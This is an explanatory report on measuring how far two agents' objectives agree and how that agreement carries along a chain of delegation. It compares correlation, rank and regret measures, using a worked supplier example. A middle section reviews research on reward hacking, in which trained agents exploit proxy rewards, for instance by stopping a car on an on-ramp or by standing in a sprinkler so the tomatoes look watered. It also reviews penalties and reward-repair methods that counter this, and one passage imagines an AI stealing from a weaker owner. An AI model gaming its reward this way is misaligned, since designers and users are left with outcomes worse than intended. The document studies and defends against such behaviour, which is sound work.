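# Measuring partial alignment between two agents' objectives, and what happens to it along a chain of delegation

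## What does it mean for two agents' objectives to be partly aligned?

The alignment of two agents is the degree to which their objectives agree. It matters most in delegation, where one party (the principal) leaves a choice to another (the agent) and has to accept the result. A client and a broker, or a user and a software assistant, rarely want exactly the same thing or exactly opposite things. Game theorists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure the cases in between: correlations between the two agents' payoffs, measures of how much one agent loses when the other gets its way, distances between reward functions, and misalignment scores tied to a particular task. Most of these measures compare two parties, but delegation often involves more, as when an agent passes the job to a second agent, who passes it to a third. It is not obvious that measuring alignment at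 each step allows any conclusion about alignment between the first party and the last.

### Full agreement and full opposition

Game theory defines both ends of the scale exactly. A game in normal form is a table with a cell for each combination of the players' actions, and each cell holds one payoff per player. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's standard textbook, *Multiagent Systems* (2009), defines a common-payoff game as one in which all players receive the same payoff in every cell. Its example is two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Both get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't, so they have no conflict and only need to coordinate. Constant-sum games are at the other end of the scale, because the two players' payoffs add up to the same constant in every cell. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. One takes both coins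 if the faces match and the other takes both if they differ, so each player wins what the other loses.

Full opposition has a clear meaning only between two agents. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoffs cancel the sum of everyone else's. This is one reason to measure alignment pair by pair, even in a chain of three or more agents.

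Most games lie between pure common interest and pure conflict. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple would much rather see a film together than apart, but each prefers a different film. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) proves that every normal-form game is the sum of a common-interest part, a zero-sum part, a part equivalent to both kinds of game, and a nonstrategic part. This decomposition is helpful, but it doesn't settle what partial alignment means in delegation. The nonstrategic part contains the payoffs that a player's own action cannot change. A principal who has delegated the whole choice cannot change any of her payoffs, so the decomposition would put everything she cares about in the part that has no bearing on strategy (this last step is this report's inference, not a result from the paper).

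In *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2021) assumed that constant-sum games provide maximally unaligned incentives and common-payoff games maximally aligned ones. He asked what further information one would need, given an arbitrary payoff table with two actions per player, to produce a real number for how aligned the players are. Readers suggested the correlation between the payoffs, the share of preferred cells that the players have in common, and the sum of payoffs compared with the best and worst possible sums. Turner accepted an answer by Vanessa Kosoy, which measures how well one player's choice serves the other.

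How far two agents' *objectives* agree depends only on their payoffs, but how well one agent's *conduct* serves another also depends on what that agent does. It is easy to mistake a measure of one for a measure of the other. Turner and one reader seem to have been talking about these different things. The reader thought the question itself was backward, since the payoff table already determines how aligned the players are. Turner replied that players need not choose what is best for them. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, though each can settle for a hare alone. If you choose "stag", a partner who answers with "hare" hurts you and gains nothing himself. He seems less aligned with you than a partner who answers with "stag", even though the payoff table is the same. Both were right, the reader about objectives and Turner about conduct.

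### Why the same preferences have many utility functions

All of this assumes that the payoffs are utilities, which can be derived from an agent's preferences over gambles. Suppose a firm is choosing among three suppliers, x, y and z, and likes x best and y least. To find the utility of z, we look for the gamble between x and y that the firm considers exactly as good as getting z for certain. If that gamble is a fair coin flip, then z has utility 0.5 on a scale where x has 1 and y has 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this procedure works for any agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few axioms, including that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences don't run in circles. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown present the theorem, such an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function.

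Utility is different from money. Most people would take a sure 999,999 dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing, but an agent offered the same figures in units of utility would take the gamble, because utility is defined so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. So the firm's 0.5 for z doesn't mean that z saves half as much as x.

The zero and the unit of the scale don't mean anything either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the utility function as "unique up to positive affine transformation": multiplying all the utilities by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each gives utilities that represent the same preferences. The firm's utilities for x, y and z could be (1, 0, 0.5), (10, 0, 5) or (107, 7, 57). Rescaling preserves the ratios between intervals. In the ice cream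 example in the LessWrong entry *utility function*, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla under any rescaling. For the firm, the step from y to z is half the step from y to x.

This freedom is harmless for one agent, but it makes subtracting one agent's utility function from another's an unreliable way to compare them. A University of British Columbia lecture, *Analyzing Games* (2006), compares this to looking for the outcome with the most revenue without knowing what currency each agent's payoff is in. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on comparing the objectives of learning systems, describes two ways subtraction can fail. Multiplying an objective by a large constant takes it far from the original, although the two rank everything identically. Shrinking an objective and its exact opposite towards zero brings them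 close together, although they disagree about everything. With the firm's numbers, (1, 0, 0.5) and (100, 0, 50) differ by 99 at x but express the same preferences, while (0.01, 0, 0.005) and (−0.01, 0, −0.005) never differ by more than 0.02 but express opposite preferences (author's own arithmetic).

The definitions of full agreement and full opposition should not depend on how each agent's utility is scaled. If we double one player's payoffs in matching pennies, the two players' payoffs no longer sum to the same constant in every outcome, but neither player's preferences have changed. We can therefore say that two agents fully agree when each one's utility is a positive rescaling of the other's, and are fully opposed when each one's utility is a positive rescaling of the other's negative.

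The usual remedy is to normalise the utility functions before comparing them. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) subtract a constant from each function and divide by a measure of its size, so that two functions are equal exactly when they represent the same preferences. There are many ways to choose the constant and the measure, and the choice influences which disagreements affect the result most. Perhaps the simplest is to put an agent's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, as above for the firm.

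### Objectives over many steps

Choosing among three suppliers takes one move, but many delegated tasks take several. Computer scientists model these tasks with a Markov decision process, which describes an environment where an agent acts step by step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a starting state (possibly random), a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

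Garrido-Merchán's smallest example is a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, the only reward is 1 for entering the right-hand cell, and the discount factor is 0.9. The policy "always move right" has an expected return of about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left one. If steps never failed, the return from the left cell would be 0.9, because the reward would come on the second step and be discounted once (author's own arithmetic).

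A single choice is a decision process with one state and one step, where reward, return and utility are the same. Common payoffs then correspond to a shared reward function, and zero-sum payoffs to two reward functions that are negatives of each other. Turner's question therefore applies to reward functions too. But two reward functions can differ at many steps, without either being a rescaling of the other, and still rank all policies in the same order. A comparison of reward functions has to ignore those differences as well as differences of scale.

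### A firm, a buying agent and a sub-agent

Now let the firm, A, hand the choice of supplier to a buying agent, B, and let B pass it on to a sub-agent, C. Each act of delegation is one hop, so this chain has two. C makes the choice, and all three live with the result. Each agent's utilities run from 0 for its worst supplier to 1 for its best:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the firm | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
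| B, the buying agent | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C, the sub-agent | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they could easily arise in practice. Supplier z may be slow to answer letters, which is a nuisance to the agents who write them but only a moderate one to the firm. Supplier y may answer at once but ship poor parts, which the firm has to use and the agents never see.

As before, B's 0.95 for y means that B finds y exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of x and a 5% chance of z. Neither hop looks alarming on its own. A and B have the same favourite, x. B and C both put z last by a wide margin and differ only over whether x or y is slightly better. Yet C's favourite, y, is the supplier A likes least.

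Nobody in this story has exceeded their authority. The table covers only objectives, which *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) treats as separate from authority. A controller can share people's objectives even if they never appointed it, and a properly authorised representative can make a decision that goes against those objectives.

### What one may ask of a measure

The discussion so far suggests six requirements for a measure of partial alignment. Sourbut and colleagues state a related set formally for their own setting. The list here is looser, and a measure can be useful without meeting every requirement.

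1. Rescaling either agent's utility should leave the number unchanged. This excludes more than it may seem to. One of Turner's readers wanted to judge alignment by whether the sum of the two payoffs is large compared with the best individual payoff, and conceded that the comparison fails this test.

2. The number should be right at the extremes, with its highest value for identical preferences and its lowest for opposite ones. An agent that is indifferent to everything falls outside the scheme. If every cell of a table holds (1, 1), the game is common-payoff and constant-sum at once, and Turner's readers disagreed over whether to call it perfectly aligned or to leave the value undefined. *The Axiom of Consent* makes it part of the definition that both objectives vary, and requires a different, distance-based treatment for constant ones.

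3. The measure should be explicit about its reference distribution, the weighting of outcomes over which it averages. Suppose z goes out of business. Over the two suppliers that remain, B prefers x and C prefers y, so two agents who seemed to agree about nearly everything are now exactly opposed, and neither has changed its mind (author's own example). *The Axiom of Consent* accordingly defines alignment only relative to a declared probability measure.

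4. It should be informative about losses. A principal wants to know how much worse off it may be, in its own utility, for having delegated. Two agents may disagree about a hundred options that neither would ever pick, at no cost to anybody, or they may agree about those hundred and disagree about the one that decides the matter.

5. It should be separate from competence. Sourbut and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a route its passenger dislikes. The car may have a different objective from the passenger, or it may have the same objective and be bad at working out routes, and the remedies are different. For this reason they also advise against weighting outcomes by how likely the agents are to reach them, because that likelihood depends on the agents' skill. They give every outcome some weight.

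6. It should be usable over several hops. A may know B well and never have heard of C. If somebody measures A against B and B against C, the two numbers ought to put some limit on how far apart A and C can be. At the extremes this is easy: if A and B fully agree and so do B and C, then A and C fully agree, and if both pairs are fully opposed, then A and C fully agree again (author's own derivation). In the middle, where real delegation takes place, it depends on the measure.

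The list deliberately omits symmetry. Distances and correlations are symmetric by definition, but nothing in the idea of alignment requires it. Some of Turner's readers counted symmetry as a defect. One argued that if one player in a prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and the other always defects, the first is perfectly aligned with the second and the second not at all with the first. That argument is about conduct, but in the supplier table the objectives themselves are asymmetric. Choosing C's favourite supplier gives the firm its worst one, while choosing the firm's favourite gives C x, which it likes almost as much as its own favourite. Whether a single symmetric number for A and C is acceptable depends on whose losses one wants to know about, which in delegation are usually the principal's.

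## How well does the correlation between two agents' payoffs measure their alignment?

Correlation is a poor guide to how much a principal can lose, though it is probably the first measure of alignment that comes to mind. One reply to Turner's LessWrong question, *how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, proposed the correlation between the players' payoffs because it is −1 in a zero-sum game, +1 when the payoffs match and 0 when they are independent. It is also easy to compute and doesn't depend on how either player scales their utilities.

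### Computing the correlation

The usual version is the Pearson correlation. It starts from a reference distribution, which gives each option a weight. For each agent, take the weighted average of its utilities and subtract that average from the utility of every option. This leaves a deviation for each option, which is positive if the agent likes the option better than average. Then combine the two agents' deviations:

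correlation = average of (A's deviation × B's deviation) ÷ (A's standard deviation × B's standard deviation)

The standard deviation of an agent's payoffs is the square root of their average squared deviation from the mean. Dividing the covariance of the two agents' payoffs by both standard deviations keeps the correlation between −1 and 1.

Take the firm A and its buying agent B, with equal weight on each supplier. A's utilities for x, y and z are (1, 0, 0.5), which average 0.5, so its deviations are (0.5, −0.5, 0). B's utilities are (1, 0.95, 0), which average 0.65, so its deviations are (0.35, 0.30, −0.65). The products are 0.175 for x, −0.15 for y and 0 for z. The agreement about x almost exactly cancels the disagreement about y, and z contributes nothing because A finds it exactly average. The correlation is 0.04. The same steps give the other two pairs (author's own arithmetic):

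| | Pearson correlation | Angle | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 87° | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.99 | 8° | 0.33 |
| A and C | −0.09 | 95° | −0.33 |

The angles come from drawing each agent's deviations as an arrow in a space with one axis per option. With equal weights, the Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows (unequal weights stretch the axes first). Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive constant only changes its arrow's length, and adding a constant has no effect because the average shifts by the same amount. As long as every option has some weight, the arrows point the same way exactly when the agents fully agree and in opposite directions exactly when they are fully opposed, so the correlation is right at both extremes. If an agent is indifferent among all the options, its arrow has length zero and no direction, so the correlation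 is undefined. In a chain from A to B to C, the angle between A and C can't exceed the sum of the angles between A and B and between B and C, but this bound helps little unless alignment is close to perfect at both hops.

A correlation near 0 is harder to interpret. One of Turner's readers wanted 0 to stand for complete disinterest, and gave a table in which each player controls its own payoff and cannot affect the other's. The correlation in that table is 0 (author's own arithmetic). But A and B also have a correlation close to 0, even though they care a lot about each other's choices. They agree strongly that x is better than z and disagree strongly about y and z.

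Kendall's tau uses only the order in which each agent ranks the options. It is the share of pairs of options that the two agents rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. A and B agree that x beats y and that x beats z, but disagree about y and z, so their tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. B and C also agree on two of the three pairs, so their tau is the same.

Because tau ignores the sizes of payoff differences, it rates the two hops as equally well aligned, although B and C differ only over which of two nearly equal suppliers is slightly better. Tau is still useful when one trusts the rankings but not the numbers behind them, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient applies the same idea to people's rankings of an agent's behaviour. Tau can also be written in terms of the Pearson correlation. If neither agent is indifferent between any two options, the Pearson correlation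 for a single pair of options is +1 when the agents rank them the same way and −1 when they don't, and tau is the average of these correlations over all pairs (author's own derivation).

### High correlation, total loss

The correlation between A and B is only 0.04, yet the firm would lose nothing by letting B choose, because B would pick x, the firm's favourite. A high correlation can also come with a large loss. Suppose A and B value 99 of 100 options identically, with utilities evenly spaced from 0 to 1, but A values the last option at 0 and B values it at 1.01.

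The correlation between A's and B's payoffs is 0.94, and Kendall's tau is 0.96. But B's favourite is the last option, which is tied for worst for A (author's own arithmetic). If A delegates to B because of the high correlation, A gets its worst possible result.

The correlation is high because it averages over all 100 options, and A and B disagree about just one. Adding more options that they agree about and B would never pick raises it further. With 999 shared options instead of 99, it is 0.994, and B still chooses the one that A values at 0 (author's own arithmetic). So no correlation short of 1 rules out a total loss unless one also limits the number of options.

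### The choice of reference distribution

The figures for the suppliers give x, y and z equal weight. If we put 45% of the weight on x, 45% on z and 10% on y, the correlation between A and B rises from 0.04 to 0.51. If we put 10% on x and 45% on each of y and z, it falls to −0.46 (author's own arithmetic). The payoffs are the same under all three weightings. Whenever two agents agree about one pair of options and disagree about another, we can get any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 by choosing the weights. Putting nearly all the weight on the first pair brings the correlation close to 1, and putting nearly all of it on the second brings it close to −1 (author's own derivation).

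One natural choice is to weight options by how often they come up in ordinary practice. This works as long as the agent behaves in the ordinary way. But an agent that pursues its own utility looks for the options it rates highest, and these may have been rare in ordinary practice. The 100 options show how this goes wrong. Suppose B doesn't always take its favourite, but picks at random from its top few (author's own arithmetic):

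| B picks at random from | A's expected utility |
|---|---|
| all 100 options | 0.495 |
| its top 50 | 0.740 |
| its top 10 | 0.863 |
| its top 5 | 0.788 |
| its top 2 | 0.500 |
| its top 1 | 0 |

At first, A does better as B becomes choosier, as a correlation of 0.94 would suggest. After that, A does worse, because the one option they disagree about makes up a growing share of what B might pick. The correlation was accurate for the distribution we measured it on, but B's optimisation changed the distribution its choice came from.

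### Reward hacking with positively correlated rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, have studied this problem as *reward hacking*. The designers can't write down exactly what they want (the true reward), so they train the agent on a substitute (the proxy reward). The agent then learns a policy that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. In terms of delegation, the true reward is the principal's objective and the proxy is the agent's.

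Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic control, a government's response to COVID, blood glucose control and an Atari game. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In one traffic task, the designers cared about commuting time, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Small models learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models learned to stop the car on the on-ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

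Pan and colleagues tested whether reward hacking occurred because the proxies correlated poorly with the true reward. They took two versions of each agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where it scored highest on the proxy, and computed the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward from 30 runs of each. The correlation was lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, but it was still high in most cases, and reward hacking happened anyway. The correlation was still somewhat informative, since very highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the one negatively correlated pair, which used speed in place of commuting time, showed the most.

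### A definition based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this pattern into a definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind. They represent that behaviour by a *base policy*, and weight each state-action pair by how often the base policy reaches it, with later visits discounted. These weights, called the policy's *occupancy measure*, are the reference distribution. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its Pearson correlation with the true reward under these weights is a positive number r. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if an optimal policy for it does this.

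Requiring r to be positive excludes an agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward. Such training would lower the true reward, but nobody would describe it as exploiting a reasonable proxy. Using the base policy as a threshold means that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking unless it is worse than the starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues consider earlier definitions too strict. One required the proxy to be a rescaling of the true reward. Another required the two to differ by no more than a fixed amount everywhere, though in realistic cases they can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in states that the base policy rarely visits.

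We apply the definition to both examples, using a base policy that picks options at random. In the 100-option case, B's utility is a hackable proxy for A's despite an r of 0.94, because B's favourite option gives A 0, while a random pick gives A 0.495 on average. With the suppliers, r is only 0.04, but B's utility isn't hackable because B's favourite is also A's (author's own application).

The traffic task shows how much the correlation depends on the base policy. Under their own agents' behaviour, Pan and colleagues found that speed was negatively correlated with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used a base policy modelled on human driving and found a clear positive correlation between speed and shorter commutes. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but human drivers rarely stop permanently on an on-ramp, so speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes under human driving.

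### How much a correlation can guarantee

A correlation does guarantee something if we also know how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the following bound:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in units of its reward's standard deviation under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how different the two occupancy measures are. It is the sum, over every state and action, of the squared difference between the two weights divided by the base policy's weight. It is 0 if nothing has changed and very large if the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely did. If the new policy does something the base policy never did, there is no guarantee.

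The proof scales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, and it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average of this remainder only by shifting weight towards states and actions where it is high. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its factors, the increase can't exceed √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from a gain in the true reward.

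If B picks at random from its top 10 of the 100 options, χ² is 9 and the bound guarantees A an expected utility of at least 0.667 (all figures here are the author's own arithmetic). A actually gets 0.863, compared with 0.495 under the base policy. If B always takes its favourite, χ² is 99 and the bound falls to −0.015, which rules nothing out because A's worst option is worth 0. A gets 0 in this case, so the bound is almost exact.

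An additional lemma shows that a weaker correlation does not allow a larger gain, despite the factor 1/r. The guaranteed gain is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. The second factor is about 0.70 for r = 0.94, 0.27 for r = 0.5 and 0.05 for r = 0.1 (this report's arithmetic). The paper at one point describes the bound as decreasing in r, but this factor increases with r.

The result has two practical limits. Using the bound requires knowing r, and therefore having some idea of the true reward under ordinary behaviour. The bound also protects against hacking but does not guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy would improve both rewards but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero.

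### Do the penalties work?

The bound suggests training a policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a model on a reward function learned from people's preferences. Their penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares how likely the old and new policies are to take each action in a given state, whereas the χ² penalty compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there.

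The difference matters when small changes add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the base policy, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee that true reward won't fall. The χ² divergence also grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy starts doing things the base policy rarely did.

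They tested these penalties in five environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues' work: traffic, a pandemic and glucose control. The fourth was RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the fifth, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

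| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

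In all five environments, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimising it without a penalty made outcomes much worse. This is good evidence that a positive correlation offers no protection by itself. The evidence for the χ² penalty is encouraging but has limits. Each figure uses the best of several penalty strengths, and it is hard to see how a designer would identify the best one without measuring the true reward. A variant based only on states did worse in traffic (−2.18) than either penalty on actions. Staying close to the base policy can also mean giving up most of the possible improvement. The χ² penalty achieved about 86% of the available gain in the glucose task but only 11% in the pandemic task (author's own arithmetic). In RLHF, the χ² penalties on actions and on occupancy coincide, and the advantage over KL was small. The "true"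 reward there was a stand-in for human judgement, and the researchers didn't train on it directly because they had found that it could be hacked too.

A penalty of this kind is most useful when the base policy is already good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses cases where no such policy is available. Its method corrects the proxy and leaves the agent free to move away from the base policy. It first trains a policy on the proxy, then collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. It uses these preferences to learn a correction, adds it to the proxy, and repeats the procedure. The correction is meant to change the proxy only where it ranks two runs wrongly, and to do so by lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the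 better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that reward some bad behaviour too highly.

This approach collects information about the options that the optimising agent ends up reaching. With the 100 options, a randomly chosen pair has only a 2% chance of including the one that A and B disagree about, while a comparison between B's favourite and a random alternative always includes it (author's own arithmetic). On the benchmark tasks that Pan and colleagues introduced, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat all the alternatives they tried and needed far fewer preferences. However, those preferences came from a statistical model of a human judge, not from people.

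### Correlation as an index of alignment

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses the rank correlation between two debaters' payoffs as an index of harmony and conflict, without optimising anything against it. The paper models a debate between two people who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each debater's utility is the number of true beliefs they end up with, times a weight for how much they care about truth, minus the number of times they changed their mind.

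Before computing the correlation, they remove dominated strategies, those that a player never has reason to prefer to some alternative. This amounts to choosing a reference distribution, and it can leave the correlation undefined. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Pearson correlation over all four cells is −0.69, but removing the dominated strategies leaves only the cell where both players defect, so the correlation is undefined (author's own arithmetic). It was also undefined in parts of Handfield and colleagues' model, where a single dominant strategy remained.

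The index was always positive where it was defined, and the paper concludes from this that there is always some room for cooperation. Yet the same model contains several situations in which each debater's best choice leaves both worse off than they could be. In some of these, each debater would rather leave the other to refute false positions. Players with positively correlated payoffs like many of the same outcomes but may still fail to reach them.

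*The Axiom of Consent* proposes an index of friction between a decision-maker and the people affected, equal to the stakes × (1 + information deficit) ÷ (1 + correlation). In simulations with learning agents, this index predicted lost reward less well than a model that gave each input a separate effect. Raising the correlation between the agents' targets reduced the loss when they competed over a shared resource, but had no detectable effect when their tasks were separable. The paper therefore describes the correlation between targets as a narrow proxy, not a general measure of alignment.

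It also warns against averaging correlations over several people. Suppose a decision-maker has a correlation of 0.9 with one person and −0.5 with another, with stakes of 1 for each and no information deficit. The average correlation is 0.2, which suggests mild agreement with both. The formula gives a friction of 0.83 for that average, but 0.53 and 2 for the two people separately, for a mean of 1.26 (author's own arithmetic).

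## How much does one agent lose when another's objective is pursued?

An agent's regret is the utility it loses by not getting its best option. When B chooses for A, we subtract the utility of what A gets from the utility of A's best option, then divide by the utility gap between A's best and worst options. The result runs from 0, when A gets its best option, to 1, when A gets its worst. Regret is closer than correlation to what a principal wants to know. In the example with 100 options, the correlation was 0.94 but A's regret was 1.

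To use regret to measure alignment, we have to decide which choice to look at. It could be the choice B actually makes, the choice that would be best for B, or the most damaging change B would be willing to make. These can give very different numbers for the same two agents.

### Scoring the choice B actually makes

Vanessa Kosoy's answer to Turner's question on LessWrong scores an actual choice. Her definition covers games in which both players act. Hold A's strategy fixed and consider everything B could do in response. B's alignment with A is then

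(A's expected utility − the lowest B could have given A) ÷ (the highest B could have given A − the lowest B could have given A)

B scores 1 for doing the best it could for A and 0 for doing the worst. In a stag hunt where A goes after the stag, B scores 1 for joining in and 0 for going after a hare. In pure delegation A makes no move, so the score is A's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. B would score 1 for choosing supplier x, 0.5 for z and 0 for y. A's regret is one minus the score.

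The formula doesn't include B's utility. Kosoy suggested adding it by making an assumption about B's behavior. One could assume that B plays its best response to A's strategy, or that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

One reader objected that this was a type error, because agents and incentives can be aligned or misaligned, while outcomes are only good or bad for A. Turner had asked about the incentives in a payoff table. When we call an agent aligned, we also mean that it would tend to act well in a wide range of situations. The score could capture this if we treated everything the agent does as one move in an enormous game. But a high score would then mean only that the agent's behaviour as a whole is good for us, which we could say without the formula.

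Another commenter liked that the score can ignore B's utility, because a selfless B could then score 1 even in a zero-sum game by letting A win. The reader who objected also suggested a partial repair, which is to use the score B would get by maximising its own payoff. Whatever A does, this is 0 in a constant-sum game and 1 in a common-payoff game, as Turner wanted. For games between these extremes, it can be crude. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish B always defects and scores 0, the same as in matching pennies, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (author's own application).

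The score also depends on the solution concept. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability. Once A does this, nothing B does can change A's expected payoff, so the formula divides zero by zero. Kosoy pointed this out and proposed letting B choose after seeing A's strategy. If A shows heads and wins on a match, B shows tails and the score is 0, as it should be in a game of pure conflict. But if A can randomise and B sees only the odds, the problem returns (author's own derivation).

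The Battle of the Sexes has the opposite problem, because it has several equilibria and B's score depends on which one the couple reach, even though their preferences stay the same. Suppose each partner gets 2 for seeing their own favourite film together, 1 for seeing the other's favourite together and 0 for going alone. If the couple meet at either film, B scores 1. This is true even at B's favourite, because once A has decided to go there, B can do no better for A than to go too. In a third equilibrium, each partner goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, and B scores only 1/3 (author's own arithmetic).

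Behaviour depends on power and skill as well as goals. One reader imagined an AI that steals from its weaker owner because it can do so safely, while the owner would be killed for stealing from it. If the owner then becomes as powerful as the AI, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma, and an AI with the right decision theory would cooperate. A measure based on behaviour would now rate the AI as aligned, though only the owner's power has changed. The reader was defending a different measure, which ranks B's actions by how good they are for A and again by how good they are for B, and compares the two rankings. But the argument also applies to Kosoy's score if B behaves like this AI. Skill causes a similar problem, because B gets the same score for ordering y by mistake as for ordering it on purpose.

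I would therefore use Kosoy's score to review decisions an agent has already made. A principal who is still deciding whether to delegate needs a measure of the agent's objective.

### Regret at the optimum and worst-case regret

*Regret at the optimum* is how much A loses when B gets its favourite option. If B has several favourites, we count the one that is worst for A. A and B share a favourite, x, so A's regret at B's optimum is 0. C's favourite is y, which B values at 0.95, so B's regret at C's optimum is 0.05. Regret need not be symmetric, since C's regret at B's optimum is 0.1.

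*Worst-case regret* is the most A can lose, as a share of A's range, when any policy is replaced by one with at least as high an expected return under B's reward function. Skalse and colleagues use it to judge measures of distance between reward functions. Regret at the optimum is the special case where A's best policy is replaced by B's, so it can never exceed worst-case regret.

In the supplier example, policies are gambles over x, y and z. B is indifferent between y and a gamble with a 95% chance of x and a 5% chance of z, so it would accept a switch from the gamble to y. That switch would reduce A's utility from 0.975 to 0. The worst change for B that C would accept is from x to a gamble with a 90% chance of y and a 10% chance of z. C values both at 0.9, but B's utility would fall from 1 to 0.855 (author's own arithmetic).

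| | Correlation | Regret at the optimum | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss under B's objective | 0.04 | 0 | 0.975 |
| B's loss under C's objective | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.145 |

If we plot each supplier as a point, with B's utility on the horizontal axis and A's on the vertical axis, the three points form a triangle. Every gamble lies inside the triangle or on its edge. A's worst-case regret is the furthest we can move down within the triangle without moving left (author's own derivation). For A and B, this move is a vertical line from just below x down to y.

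For the firm, regret at B's optimum is 0, but worst-case regret is 0.975. Regret at the optimum is the relevant measure if B is free to choose, chooses competently and can get its favourite, but it can change abruptly if any of these conditions fails. Suppose orders placed with x sometimes fall through and z has to fill them. If 96% of orders succeed, B still orders from x. If only 94% succeed, B values the risky order at 0.94 and switches to y. The firm values the risky order at 0.97, so a small drop in x's reliability raises the firm's loss from 0 to 0.97 (author's own arithmetic). The worst-case regret shows in advance that a loss this large is possible.

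Because the worst-case regret is low, B can let C replace any plan with another that C likes at least as much, and B will lose at most 14.5% of its range. The same limit applies to B's total loss over a long series of such changes, because C must like the last plan at least as much as the first (author's own derivation).

Worst-case regret can be very pessimistic. A score of 0.975 is close to the 1 that A would get with a completely opposed agent, even though B would order from A's favourite supplier if it could. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more lenient measures.

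One could instead train an agent on B's objective and see how well it serves A. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from poor training rather than a bad objective. They prefer to compare the objectives directly, using distances that bound worst-case regret from above and below.

### A guarantee from the largest disagreement

A principal rarely knows the agent's utilities in full, but a limit on how far they differ from its own is enough for a guarantee. Suppose A's and B's utilities are on a common scale and differ by at most e for every option. Then:

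A's utility for A's favourite
≤ B's utility for A's favourite + e
≤ B's utility for B's favourite + e
≤ A's utility for B's favourite + 2e

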